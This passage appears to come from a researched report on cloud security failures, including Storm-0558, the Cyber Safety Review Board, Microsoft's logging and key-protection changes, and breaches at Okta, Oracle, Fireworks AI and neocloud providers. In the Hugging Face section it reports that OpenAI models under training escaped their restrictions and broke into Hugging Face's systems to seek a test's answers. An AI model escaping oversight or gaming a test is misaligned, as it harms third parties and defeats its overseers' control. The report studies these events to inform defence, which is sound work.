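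When Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene asked Smith whether any of Microsoft's competitors sat on the Board, he said yes, and called it "probably a mistake" to appoint people who work for competitors of a company under review. He added that he was less concerned about how this review had gone than about future ones. Heather Adkins of Google had served as the Board's deputy chair, according to a National Academies biography, but the Microsoft report does not list her among the 12 members who participated. None of the 12 worked for Google, Amazon or Oracle at the time, which answers the most obvious form of the objection. The list gives only current affiliations, so it does not show whether members had earlier jobs or investments that mattered.

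Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who now chairs the committee, made a more general criticism in 2025, about how the government had set up the Board rather than its account of the intrusion. He wrote that the Board had "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest" and asked for a review of its structure before anyone revived it, Hanson reported. The Board's defenders have mostly accepted that its design needed work. Greene, writing in *Lawfare*, considered the structure vital but open to improvement. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, called it an imperfect mechanism that provided valuable information. Silvers, who as its former chair is hardly a neutral judge, has argued for independent reviews without conceding that the design needed work.

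### Microsoft's response

The committee's chairman, Mark Green, opened the June 2024 hearing by inviting Microsoft to say where the report might be wrong. Smith instead accepted responsibility for every finding and apologised to the people affected. He said 16 of the Board's 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft, four addressed to it alone and 12 to all cloud providers, and promised to act on all 16. He said the company had added 18 security objectives of its own and assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the work.

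Smith also accepted the criticism of Microsoft's culture. He described three changes to what the company rewards:

- For the 16 most senior executives, cybersecurity would decide one-third of the individual performance part of their annual bonus.
- Managers would discuss security with every employee in reviews twice a year, and it would count towards pay.
- An outside party would give the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and a committee of directors its own assessment of progress.

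Nadella had already told employees that if they had to choose between security and another priority, they should "Do security". Bill Gates gave Microsoft's whole workforce a very similar instruction in 2002, writing that in a choice between new features and security "we need to choose security". The Board had quoted Gates's email and concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from it. That the earlier instruction did not last is a reason for caution about the new one. The bonus rule at least ties pay to the new instruction, although it covers only part of each bonus.

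Thompson had a recent example of the problem in Recall, a feature that stores regular snapshots of a user's screen. Microsoft announced it in May 2024, the same month the company committed to putting security first. Security and privacy experts objected, and Microsoft changed the launch plans less than a week before the hearing.

The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) observed that Smith accepted responsibility at times but also deflected criticism. His response to the Board's finding that Microsoft should have detected the intrusion itself fits that description, because he accepted the finding but later defended the State Department's discovery as the way things should work.

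### What became of the Board

The Microsoft report was the last review the Board completed. On 20 January 2025, as President Donald Trump's second term began, the Department of Homeland Security removed the members of all its advisory committees, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The order also covered the department's AI Safety and Security Board, as Axios reported in *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). In his memo, quoted in SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, acting secretary Benjamine Huffman cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources".

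The dismissals ended the Board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign against American telecommunications networks. In May 2025 four senators wrote to the department asking it to re-establish the Board (*Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). Huffman had ended the memberships without formally abolishing the Board, so the department could still appoint new members, but it had announced none by late November 2026.

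No other federal body has taken over the work. Congressional committees can question executives, as the House committee did in 2024, but its members based that hearing on the Board's findings. Rosenzweig noted that CISA, which might have organised a substitute, had been without a confirmed director since January 2025.

In November 2026, Microsoft's email service faltered worldwide for most of a day. The company blamed a hidden defect in a July software fix, a surge in traffic and the unavailability of nearly 14% of its capacity, and said no attacker was involved. Hanson found that no federal agency had published an account examining this failure together with several others that month, including one that grounded flights across the country. The Board might not have taken the case, because its three completed reviews all concerned security threats rather than accidental outages. But customers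 again had only Microsoft's explanation, and this time no panel could ask follow-up questions.

Two bills would create a successor to the Board. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed an independent board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at AI companies (Johnson, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, 2026). It would have subpoena power, whereas the old Board depended on voluntary cooperation. In November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) linked that proposal to the recent outages. Both bills went to committee and will expire unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

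## What has changed in cloud logging, disclosure and key protection

Since 2024, Microsoft's customers have been able to get the log that exposed Storm-0558 without a premium licence. Their view into Microsoft's own systems has improved much less. Microsoft reports that it has rebuilt how it stores signing keys and checks tokens, but customers mostly cannot verify this.

Seven of the Cyber Safety Review Board's 25 recommendations from 2024 concern what customers and other outsiders can see. The table gives the status of these seven in late 2026.

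| No. | What the Board asked for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers stop charging extra for security logs | Microsoft has done most of this for mail |
| 5 | Providers record all access to signing keys and keep the records until at least two years after a key expires | Microsoft reports a general two-year rule for security logs |
| 7 | CISA checks the major providers' practices every year and publishes the results | Unclear whether CISA has begun |
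| 10 | A task force led by CISA sets a minimum standard: free logs of all access to customer data, the provider's own included, kept for six months | Microsoft meets part of it; unclear whether a common standard exists |
| 16 | Providers promptly correct significant errors in their statements | Microsoft has reorganised its incident messages but publishes no measure of corrections |
| 17 | Providers give public identifiers to all flaws, even those that need no action by customers | Microsoft does so for serious cloud flaws |
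| 24 | FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires free logs of access to sensitive data | Unclear |

### How the premium log became standard

In July 2023, the month it disclosed the intrusion, Microsoft promised to move its premium audit records into the standard service. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) describes the rollout, which Microsoft began in September 2023, giving priority to the Department of Defense and other federal agencies. All commercial customers had the records by May 2024, and Microsoft finished the rollout in June. CISA issued a version of the playbook to agencies in February 2024 and published the playbook for everyone in January 2025.

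The change applied to customers with an E3 or G3 licence, the cheaper licences for large organisations and government, or anything above them. The main records for mail and documents are these:

| Record | What an investigator learns | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| MailItemsAccessed | Which messages or folders someone opened | Yes |
| Send | The time, subject and attachment names of messages sent from the account | Yes |
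| Mail searches | The words someone typed into Outlook's search box | No |
| SharePoint searches | The words someone typed when looking for documents | No |

Search records can show what a spy was looking for, which a list of opened messages may not. They might not have helped against Storm-0558, because Microsoft creates mail search records when someone searches in one of its mail programs, but the group retrieved messages with scripts.

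Microsoft manages a default set of audit records for each mailbox and adds new types automatically. When an administrator switches on the record of mail searches, Microsoft stops adding new types for the mailbox owner's activity, so the organisation has to watch for them and enable them itself. In January 2025, customers on Microsoft's small-business plans also had to switch on auditing themselves, although CISA expected that to change.

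Microsoft also doubled the standard log retention period from 90 days to 180. When the Commerce Department learned of the intrusion on 23 June 2023, it had no past records of access to its mail. With 180 days of these records, it could have searched back to 25 December 2022, several months before the known campaign began, and checked Microsoft's dates for itself.

When Microsoft announced the change, it kept longer retention as a premium feature. Federal agencies must keep audit logs for much longer than 180 days, so they have to pay for longer retention or export the records to their own system. Customers also need software and staff to analyse the records, and the Board accepted that this expense would continue. CISA gives worked scenarios but no alert thresholds, because normal activity differs between organisations. Each customer therefore still has to build its own baseline of normal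 activity, which is what made State's log useful.

The log also depends on the provider's systems working, and in 2024 a fault at Microsoft lost some customers' security logs.

According to CISA's playbook, Microsoft identified the victims from MailItemsAccessed records with unexpected application identifiers. But Microsoft had not collected these records for Commerce, which lacked the premium licence. Microsoft may already have had an internal version of the log in 2023, which would fit its remark to Commerce about additional logging for its own teams. Or CISA may have simplified its account.

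### Access by the provider's own staff

Under recommendation 10, customers would also see when the provider itself accessed their data. Microsoft's expanded logs roughly meet the recommendation's terms of six months' retention at no extra charge, but MailItemsAccessed covers mail opened through a mail program or protocol. An engineer working on the underlying system may use neither, so the log may not show that access.

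Microsoft and Google offer separate products for controlling or logging their staff's access to customer content. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, a support engineer who needs to see a customer's content must get approval inside Microsoft and then from the customer. The customer can refuse, and any access it grants is time-limited. Microsoft has sold the feature with its expensive E5 licence, which once included MailItemsAccessed. Google Cloud's Access Transparency gives customers a log of what Google's staff did with their content and why, and its Access Approval lets customers require staff to get their consent first.

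Suppose that the imaginary Harbour Ministry has Customer Lockbox. The table shows how it would work for five ways of reaching Ana Ruiz's mail.

| Route to the mail | Would the ministry receive a request? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A support engineer opens the mailbox to repair a fault | Yes | This is the case the product is for |
| An engineer reaches the mail while dealing with a major outage | Possibly not | Microsoft exempts some emergencies |
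| A court orders Microsoft to hand over the mail | No | The product does not cover legal demands |
| An intruder presents a forged token | No | The mail service takes the intruder for Ana Ruiz |
| An intruder copies the mail from Microsoft's storage, bypassing the support tools | No | Nobody has filed a request |

Google's log is also incomplete, because it leaves out access that Google cannot legally disclose and work that does not target a particular customer's content.

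These products make it harder for a provider's staff to look at customer data casually, and they leave a record that an auditor can use. But they depend on staff following the approved procedure and on the provider's systems reporting it, so they are much weaker evidence that nobody reached the data by another route. Customer Lockbox, for example, would have shown customers nothing during the Storm-0558 intrusion.

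In recommendation 24, the Board proposed a federal purchasing rule that could have made records of provider access a normal part of cloud services. President Donald Trump's executive order of June 2025 kept earlier provisions for updating FedRAMP, according to Wiley Connect's *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services*. It is unclear whether those updates include the free access logs the Board wanted.

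### What Microsoft says it did to its keys

Microsoft's work on signing keys is part of its Secure Future Initiative. The figures below for September 2024 come from TechTarget, those for April 2025 from Microsoft's progress report, and those for November 2025 from its progress page.

| Date of report | Key storage | Entra ID tokens in Microsoft's own applications that standard code checks |
|---|---|---|
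| September 2024 | Hardware modules generate, store and automatically rotate the consumer and Entra ID signing keys | More than 73% |
| April 2025 | The consumer signing service has moved to confidential computing, and the Entra ID service is following | 90% |
| November 2025 | About 95% of the Entra ID signing machines have moved | More than 94% |

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that can store a key and sign with it internally. The signing service sends the device the text of a token and gets back only the signature. If the service then crashes, a copy of its memory contains tokens and signatures but no key. This design would have blocked the theft that Microsoft considers most likely, in which key material left the signing environment by mistake.

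An intruder who took over the signing service could still ask the device to sign a forged token. But unlike Storm-0558, which signed its tokens offline, the intruder would have to make each request inside Microsoft's network, where Microsoft could log it.

Some signatures may still take place outside such a device. In April 2025, Microsoft described the protection as a combination of hardware modules and virtualisation-based security, a Windows feature that isolates part of a computer's memory.

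Confidential computing adds another layer of protection by keeping a machine's memory encrypted while it runs, so someone who controls the underlying host should be unable to read a key from memory. It offers less protection if the signing machine writes its own memory to a file after a crash, because the program inside can read the decrypted data. Microsoft therefore still needs its ban on moving crash dumps out of the signing environment.

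The standard code addresses the missing issuer check that let attackers use a consumer key to get into government mailboxes. If all services used one well-tested library, Microsoft could add that check once.

The rise from 73% to 94% is substantial, but the figure is a share of tokens, so a few busy services could account for most of it. The remaining tokens might belong to many small applications with their own code, and an intruder needs a mistake in only one of them. Microsoft has extended the measurement to its consumer identity system but gives no separate percentage for it on its progress page.

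Microsoft is vaguer about the two controls that would help most if someone stole another key. It aims to check tokens against stored records of those it issued, which it says can detect forgeries. It also aims to divide keys so that each one covers less. By November 2025, it reported "high coverage for critical tokens" for the first control and said it had divided "many key types" for the second. It published no percentages for either, and readers cannot tell which tokens it considers critical.

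According to Microsoft's latest update, the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three objectives across the whole programme had reached their target, three were nearing completion and twelve had made significant progress. The report's summary does not name the objectives, and neither it nor the accompanying announcement has newer figures for signing keys or token checks.

In its July figures, Microsoft put "cross-boundary credential isolation", which limits an intruder's ability to move from one environment to another, at 98.7%, up from about 94% in April 2025. It also had more than 350 automatic detections, and was shifting from looking for known signs of attack towards looking for departures from normal behaviour. The State Department had found the intrusion with a rule of the second type.

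### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check key rotation fairly well. Microsoft publishes the public half of each signing key, so anyone can save the list regularly and see how long a key stays on it. Wiz used old copies of the list to trace the 2016 key. If Microsoft again left a key on the list for years, researchers could notice before an intruder used it. Outsiders cannot tell from the list where Microsoft keeps the private halves or whether anyone has copied one.

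Microsoft has also published the firmware, drivers and other software for Azure Integrated HSM, a security chip for its cloud servers. Specialists can search this code for flaws but cannot tell from it whether the consumer signing service uses the chip.

Confidential computing could provide stronger evidence through attestation, a signed hardware report of what software a machine is running. Customers would need these reports from the signing machines and enough information about the approved software to judge whether it was safe. A statement that 95% of the machines have moved doesn't include the reports or the information about the software.

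The Board's proposed annual check would have helped with claims that customers cannot test. Under recommendation 7, CISA would have asked each major provider which of the Board's security practices it used, published the answers, and named any company that refused to provide information. Providers would have had to make specific statements to a government agency, and customers could have compared them, though the check would have fallen short of a technical inspection.

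The government has instead produced guidance. A January 2025 executive order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for federal agencies, to develop guidelines on protecting tokens and keys in the cloud. A June 2025 order kept that instruction. NIST wrote a draft with CISA, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), and announced the final version on 15 September 2026 (NIST, 2026). The final version covers how providers and agencies should issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

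The draft addressed several of the weaknesses in the Storm-0558 case. It recommended limiting what each signing key can sign for and how long it stays valid, with the validity period depending on factors such as whether the key serves more than one tenant. Galluzzo and Regenscheid acknowledged that agencies cannot always see as much as they need to of the services they buy. They told agencies to understand their providers' designs and said providers should make their protections transparent.

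Under the draft, compliance was voluntary unless a government policy or a contract required it. A large agency might be able to write the guidance into its contract with Microsoft. Most customers have much less bargaining power, and even with a contract they would need some way to find out whether the provider had complied.

### Records for the next key theft

Microsoft lacked the logs to establish how it lost the 2016 key. It now requires its services to keep security logs for at least two years. In November 2025, it reported that more than 72% of services fully followed its standard log format and that six of seven major log categories met its minimum retention standards.

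A two-year rule might not have solved the original case. State contacted Microsoft on 16 June 2023, so records from before 16 June 2021 would have been old enough to delete. Those records would have covered roughly the first two months of the group's access to the corporate network, as well as the April 2021 crash in Microsoft's original explanation.

Under the Board's proposed rule, a key that works for one month requires about 25 months of logs, so frequent rotation makes Microsoft's simpler rule almost sufficient. The difference becomes serious if a key stays in use for years, as the 2016 key did. The Board also suggested keeping some especially valuable logs for ten years or more.

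Retaining logs helps only if the system records the right events. The Board asked providers to log every access to signing keys and analyse those logs continuously. Microsoft's progress page gives figures for security logs in general, which do not show whether its key stores meet that standard. Customers do not receive Microsoft's internal logs, so they could find out only if Microsoft or an official investigator told them.

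### Public identifiers for cloud flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives software flaws public identifiers, which help customers find out what they need to patch. Providers often issued no identifiers for cloud flaws they fixed themselves, because customers had nothing to install. The Board disagreed with this practice, citing Exchange Online's missing issuer check as an example, because customers also judge a provider by its history of flaws.

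Microsoft now publishes identifiers (CVEs) for some of these flaws. From January 2025 to its November report, it published 1,096 CVEs, of which 53 (about 5%) were for cloud flaws that required no action from customers. Google committed in November 2024 to publish similar identifiers for critical flaws in Google Cloud.

The Board had asked for disclosure of all flaws, but Microsoft's stated objective covers only those of high severity. The provider decides how severe a flaw is, and outsiders usually cannot examine the repaired system to check. Counts of disclosed flaws are also a poor way to compare providers, because a company that discloses many flaws looks worse than one that finds as many and discloses none.

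Customers can now learn from an identifier that a weakness existed. They still need their own logs or a warning from the provider to learn whether an intruder used it against them.

### Corrections and warnings

A dedicated team at Microsoft has standardised the company's messages to customers about incidents, and Microsoft says this has made them faster and more transparent. The programme's objective also mentions accuracy, but the progress page has no figures on errors or on how long corrections take.

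It is hard for outsiders to know whether Microsoft would now correct a mistake like the crash-dump one within days. They can judge only when an error comes to light, as that one did under the Board's questioning.

Later accounts have also dropped the uncertainty about when the key was stolen. CISA's playbook states as fact that Storm-0558 obtained it "late in 2021". The Board had reported nine months earlier that nobody knew when the theft happened, and even Microsoft's leading theory relies on access that ended in August 2021.

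Microsoft has improved how it warns organisations about state-backed attacks. Some victims in 2023 mistook its messages for spam. It now shows these warnings inside its security product, Microsoft Defender, along with information about the group responsible. A security team is more likely to trust a warning there than an unexpected email, but this does little for people with personal accounts, who made up most of the individual victims.

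### Which kind of visibility has advanced further

The biggest improvement for tenants is that they can see more of how others use their data. They can get MailItemsAccessed records on a standard licence, look back twice as far in the logs and record what someone searched for. They can confirm these improvements by opening a message and looking for the record.

Customers' ability to see what happens inside the provider has improved more slowly, and the improvement is harder to verify. Identifiers for cloud flaws and published chip firmware give customers real information, but only what the provider chooses to include. Customer Lockbox shows customers some of the provider's activity, as long as staff follow the procedure. To judge how well signing keys are protected, customers rely mainly on Microsoft's progress reports.

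The difference is partly because signing records are harder to share than mail records. Microsoft was already selling the mail records, so it could extend them by changing its licences and storing more data. Records from a shared signing system contain information about other tenants and could help an intruder if Microsoft released them in full. NIST's draft guidance accordingly left infrastructure-level logging with the provider. These risks are a good reason not to send every customer the raw logs, but they don't explain why an independent examiner could not inspect the logs and publish the result.

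## Who noticed first in other provider failures

The State Department's discovery was unusual. In nine comparable cases between 2023 and 2026, customers clearly noticed first only once, at the login company Okta. Providers found four of the failures themselves, outside researchers found two, and a thief revealed one by offering the stolen data for sale. In the remaining case, it is unclear who noticed first. Whoever noticed first, customers usually depended on the provider to learn the extent of the damage, and several providers understated it initially.

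### Okta: two customers against the provider's own search

Okta runs login systems for other companies. In late September 2023 an intruder used a stolen login to enter Okta's customer-support system, where customers had uploaded recordings of their browser traffic to help staff diagnose faults. Some recordings contained session tokens, which keep a user signed in. The intruder could use one of these tokens to act as the administrator who had made the recording.

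The password-manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, a day after the intruder's access began. One of its IT staff had received an email about a report they had never requested, listing the company's Okta administrators. On 2 October the security company BeyondTrust reported that someone had tried to use an administrator's session within 30 minutes of the administrator uploading a recording to Okta. The timing suggested the leak was at Okta.

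Okta searched its logs for two weeks without finding the intruder's downloads. It was looking for records of files opened through support cases, but the intruder had used a separate list of files, which produced a different type of record. On 13 October, BeyondTrust gave Okta a suspicious internet address, and Okta searched for it and found the right records. Okta disabled the stolen login on 17 October, 18 days after 1Password's report.

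Like the State Department, both customers could see the misuse but not its cause. Okta had records that showed the cause, but it needed a clue from a customer to find them.

Okta told its customers that the intruder had opened files belonging to 134 of them and had hijacked sessions at five. In late November it added that the intruder had downloaded the names and email addresses of almost everyone who used the support system.

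### Oracle: a denial, then private notices

In March 2025, someone using the name "rose87168" offered to sell what they described as six million records of login data from Oracle's cloud. Oracle replied that nobody had breached Oracle Cloud and that none of its customers had lost data. The news site BleepingComputer then showed samples to several of the companies named in them, and those companies confirmed that the details were genuine.

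By early April, Oracle was privately telling customers that an intruder had obtained old login data. It later wrote to them that the intruder had taken user names from two obsolete servers. Oracle said these servers had never been part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its main cloud platform.

The denial and the notices are compatible if "Oracle Cloud" meant only the newer platform. But a customer who read the denial would reasonably have concluded that it didn't need to change any passwords. Customers got their best evidence from the thief, because they could compare the samples with their own lists of users.

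### Two failures in the logs themselves

In September 2024, a fault in Microsoft's software for uploading log data caused gaps in some customers' security logs for more than two weeks. The missing data included sign-in records from Entra ID and records for Sentinel, Microsoft's security-monitoring product. Microsoft noticed the problem within a few days, attributed it to a software bug rather than an attack, and said it had told all affected customers. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of at least two affected companies that had received no notice.

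A gap like this is easy to miss because a rule like State's Big Yellow Taxi doesn't trigger if no records arrive. A customer can set a separate alarm for a sudden fall in log volume, but that alarm cannot recover logs the provider has lost.

The other failure was a flaw in Entra ID that the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found in July 2025, later numbered CVE-2025-55241. Some Microsoft services used undocumented "actor tokens" when they acted on a user's behalf. Azure AD Graph, an older interface to Entra ID, did not properly check which tenant an actor token came from. An intruder could have exploited this in three steps:

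1. Request an actor token in a tenant of their own.
2. Wrap it in an unsigned token that named a user in the victim's tenant.
3. Present the result to the old interface, which would treat the intruder as that user.

The intruder could have chosen a global administrator, who controls the whole tenant. The missing check resembled the one missing from Exchange Online, but here an intruder did not need a stolen signing key.

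The victim's logs would have shown much less than State's did. Issuing the actor token left no record in the victim's tenant, and neither did reading data through the old interface, which did not log individual requests. An intruder could have copied lists of users, settings and some device recovery keys without leaving a trace there. Making a change, such as adding an administrator, would have created an audit record that combined the impersonated administrator's name with the name of a Microsoft service. Mollema published a search for this odd combination.

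Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of Mollema's report and said it had found no sign that anyone had abused it. Tenants could search for suspicious changes, but they had to rely on Microsoft to tell them whether an attacker had read their data. The first of the three conditions for detection by a tenant was missing because the attack passed through an interface that did not log it.

### Fireworks AI: one provider, three different views

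Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder had used them to reach the settings of customers' evaluation jobs, which included keys and tokens customers had stored there. Fireworks said at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or live requests.

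On 9 November, 34 days after the discovery, Fireworks disclosed that its investigation had found the breach also affected account and billing information. For a limited set of customers, it also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The October statement of "no evidence" may have been true, but the investigation was still at an early stage.

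Fireworks also disclosed a second breach, in which it was itself a tenant. On 23 October, intruders attacked a cloud company that hosted its research and development machines. A day later, someone reached the machines through that company and ran an unauthorised workload on them, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose article Claims Journal carried, that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Neither article says whether Fireworks or the cloud company noticed first.

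Three customers have described what happened to their data. Uber's notice did not name its provider, but TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks.

| Customer | Where the data was | First warning | Data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Cloud storage that Uber had created for the provider's work | The provider, 9 October | Driver's licence details of 149,346 people |
| Cursor, a coding-software company | A storage area that Cursor shared with Fireworks | Cursor's own monitoring, date not given | Records of coding sessions, a few containing working credentials |
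| Notion, a workspace-software company | Fireworks's systems | Fireworks, 2 November | Transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI |

In Uber's case, the provider discovered the breach early but did not prevent the theft. According to David's timeline, the intruder accessed Uber's data on 7 October, the day after Fireworks began trying to contain the breach. Uber heard from the provider on 9 October and cut its connections. By 13 October it had established that the intruder had read personal data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026).

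Uber owned the storage, so it was much better placed to notice the theft than a customer whose data was inside Fireworks, but it still missed it. Its systems raised no alert because the intruder had valid credentials (CyberSec24, *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records*, 2026). To notice the theft, Uber would have needed a baseline, like State's, of how its provider normally used the storage.

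Cursor does say that its own monitoring found unauthorised activity. In Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the company describes a chain that began with a key it had issued to Fireworks:

exposed key → copied coding records → credentials left in those records → Cursor's internal tools → another stolen credential → a malicious extension offered to Cursor's users

Cursor does not say which of these steps triggered its monitoring. If the first one did, Cursor succeeded where Uber failed. If the alarm came later, after the intruder had entered Cursor's other tools, Cursor detected a consequence of the provider's failure and then traced it back. That kind of detection is useful, but it works only if the intruder does more than copy data.

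The malicious extension posed as Anthropic's Claude Code and was available for about 11 hours on 29 October. At most 5,000 users could have received it. Cursor's *Security notice* of that day identified one malicious version, and two weeks later the company listed two. It contacted the affected customers directly and gave them lists of exposed keys to replace.

Notion had the least to go on. In Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the company gives this sequence:

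| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 November | Fireworks reports access to a small set of data; Notion finds only artificial test data in it. |
| 3 November | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks. |
| 4 November | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks. |
| 6 November | Fireworks warns that the intruders may have reached customer data. |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms the final set of affected data; Notion finds chat transcripts in it. |
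| 9 November | Notion contacts the affected customers. |

Until 6 November, Notion had reason to believe that none of its customers was affected. It acted cautiously anyway, but deleting its data could not undo any copying already done. It could not tell whose conversations the intruders had reached until Fireworks handed over the affected data. Even then, most transcripts had no label showing who had written them.

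Notion does not say which of the two breaches exposed its data. Fireworks first warned Notion 27 days after it discovered the first breach and nine days after the second. David also cautions that none of the companies has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three cases.

### SemiAnalysis: testers who could see their neighbours

Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers AI chips and data centres, tested 25 "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out the processors that train and run AI models. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that the testers saw information about other tenants, including AI labs, banks, universities and a national intelligence agency.

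In one case, a provider gave the testers a monitoring dashboard that also showed someone else's machine. They reported it, then examined the dashboard and found that its database key gave access to every customer's logs and performance figures. Only the display kept one customer's data separate from another's. The testers could see other customers' processor and storage use and the names of some of their projects.

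Another provider had left a default setting open on the fast network that connects its machines. When the testers ran an ordinary diagnostic tool, it returned 532 machine names and network endpoints, some of which identified other customers. The testers stopped there and told the provider how to fix the setting.

The most serious test involved a provider whose customers shared the software that controlled their machines. Much of that software was more than two years out of date. The testers built an attack that ran their own commands in another tenant, which the provider had set up for them. A company that ran AI models for the public used the same system, so a real intruder might have been able to read its customers' requests or alter the replies.

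Nanos and colleagues list reading other tenants' data among their results, but their detailed examples from strangers' tenants are mainly names, logs and performance figures. They demonstrated full control only between two tenants of their own, and do not describe copying a lab's model weights.

The providers learned of these weaknesses from the testers. One fixed its problem within a week, but the provider with the shared control software needed repeated reminders over several months. When providers were slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis sometimes told those providers' customers and investors. The other tenants would probably have found nothing in their own logs, because a query to the provider's central monitoring database does not pass through a customer's account.

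SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in these results. It rates AI clouds under its ClusterMAX system, which covered 84 of them in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025). The security article previews the next edition and promotes the company's testing tool. Alarming findings make independent ratings look more valuable, and readers cannot check most of them because the providers are anonymous.

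There are still good reasons to take them seriously. The testers relied on publicly known flaws and gave the providers instructions for reproducing the results. One provider, whose network SemiAnalysis had tested in 2025, asked twice for a sentence about visible endpoints to be removed or reworded, complaining about damage to its brand. It also said its engineers had since fixed the keys, which largely confirms the original finding.

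### Failures that providers caught

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected and contained an intrusion into its own systems on 13 July 2026. AI agents had got in on 9 July through the service that processes uploaded datasets, and by 11 July they had administrator access to several groups of machines. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with AI of its own.

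The agents came from OpenAI, where models under training had escaped their restrictions and were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Nanos and colleagues, OpenAI detected the activity on its side only on 19 July, six days after the victim, Hugging Face, had noticed. By the time OpenAI warned Hugging Face about stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

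In its first notice, published on 16 July, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that it was still assessing whether customer data was affected. This disclosure was more useful than an early statement of "no evidence", because customers could tell that the question was still open.

The software company Asana also discovered its own flaw, in a feature that connected AI tools to its project-management service. The feature could show one organisation's data to another. Asana found the flaw on 4 June 2025 and took the feature offline, 34 days after launching it, according to BeyondMachines. The flaw affected about 1,000 customers. A customer whose data had leaked would have had little to notice, because the data appeared on someone else's screen.

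An AI lab was the customer in another case that year. Mixpanel, which analysed visits to OpenAI's developer website, discovered in November 2025 that an attacker had copied some of its data. OpenAI told its users that it had found no evidence of any effect outside Mixpanel's systems, and it stopped using Mixpanel.

### The cases compared

The table covers Storm-0558 and the nine cases counted at the start of the section. It leaves out Mixpanel and treats the two Fireworks breaches separately.

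| Case | First to notice | Trace | Time before discovery | What tenants heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558, 2023 | A tenant | Unfamiliar application in the mail log | At least a month | Warnings before Microsoft knew the cause |
| Okta, 2023 | Tenants | Unrequested report; misuse of a session | One day | 134 customers affected, later almost all support users |
| Microsoft's lost logs, 2024 | The provider | Fault in log uploads | A few days | Notices, though some customers may have received none |
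| Asana, 2025 | The provider | Unknown | 34 days | Other organisations might have seen their data |
| Oracle, 2025 | The thief made it public | Login data offered for sale | Unclear | A denial, then private notices |
| Entra ID actor tokens, 2025 | An outside researcher | Tests of the interface | Unclear | Microsoft had fixed it and seen no abuse |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | The provider | Its own monitoring, largely AI | Four days | Some internal data affected; customer data under review |
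| AI clouds, 2026 | Outside testers | Faulty settings and old software | Unclear | Varied; SemiAnalysis warned some customers itself |
| Fireworks, 6 October 2026 | The provider | Misuse of internal credentials | Unclear | No evidence of access to datasets, later corrected |
| Fireworks, 24 October 2026 | Unclear | Unauthorised workload | Unclear | Public account 16 days later |

The Okta breach is the closest match to Storm-0558. In both cases, the intruder used stolen access inside accounts that customers were monitoring, and the customers noticed activity that made no sense for their own staff. Most of the other failures left no comparable evidence in customers' records.

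The times in the table can't be used to rank competence, because they start from different kinds of events. Hugging Face's four days run from the start of an attack, while Asana's 34 days run from the launch of a faulty feature that perhaps nobody deliberately exploited. In the actor-token and AI cloud cases, there was a weakness to find but no known theft.

### Why the cases cannot give a detection rate

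Tenants noticed first in two of these ten cases. That 20% is not a reliable estimate of how often tenants detect provider failures, because the list includes only failures that somebody noticed and that became public. Nobody knows how many failures both providers and their customers missed.

If *T* is the number of failures that tenants noticed first, *K* the number of known failures and *U* the number that nobody noticed, then the share that tenants noticed first is

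*T* / (*K* + *U*)

Here *T* is 2 and *K* is 10. The share is 20% if no failures went unnoticed and 2% if another 90 did, and the ten cases would look the same either way.

Statisticians can sometimes use two independent lists to estimate how many failures are on neither. Suppose that tenants found 20 failures, providers separately found 30, and six appeared on both lists. Tenants would have caught six of the providers' 30, or one in five. If they also caught one in five of the failures that providers missed, their 20 would be a fifth of all failures, for a total of about 100. The two lists contain 44 different failures, so about 56 would be on neither.

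That method does not work here because the two sides do not search independently. Once one side notices a failure, it usually tells the other, so nobody learns whether the other would have found it alone. Uber might eventually have noticed the theft of its drivers' data, but the provider warned it after two days. Some failures are also hard for both sides to see, so the method would underestimate how many go unnoticed.

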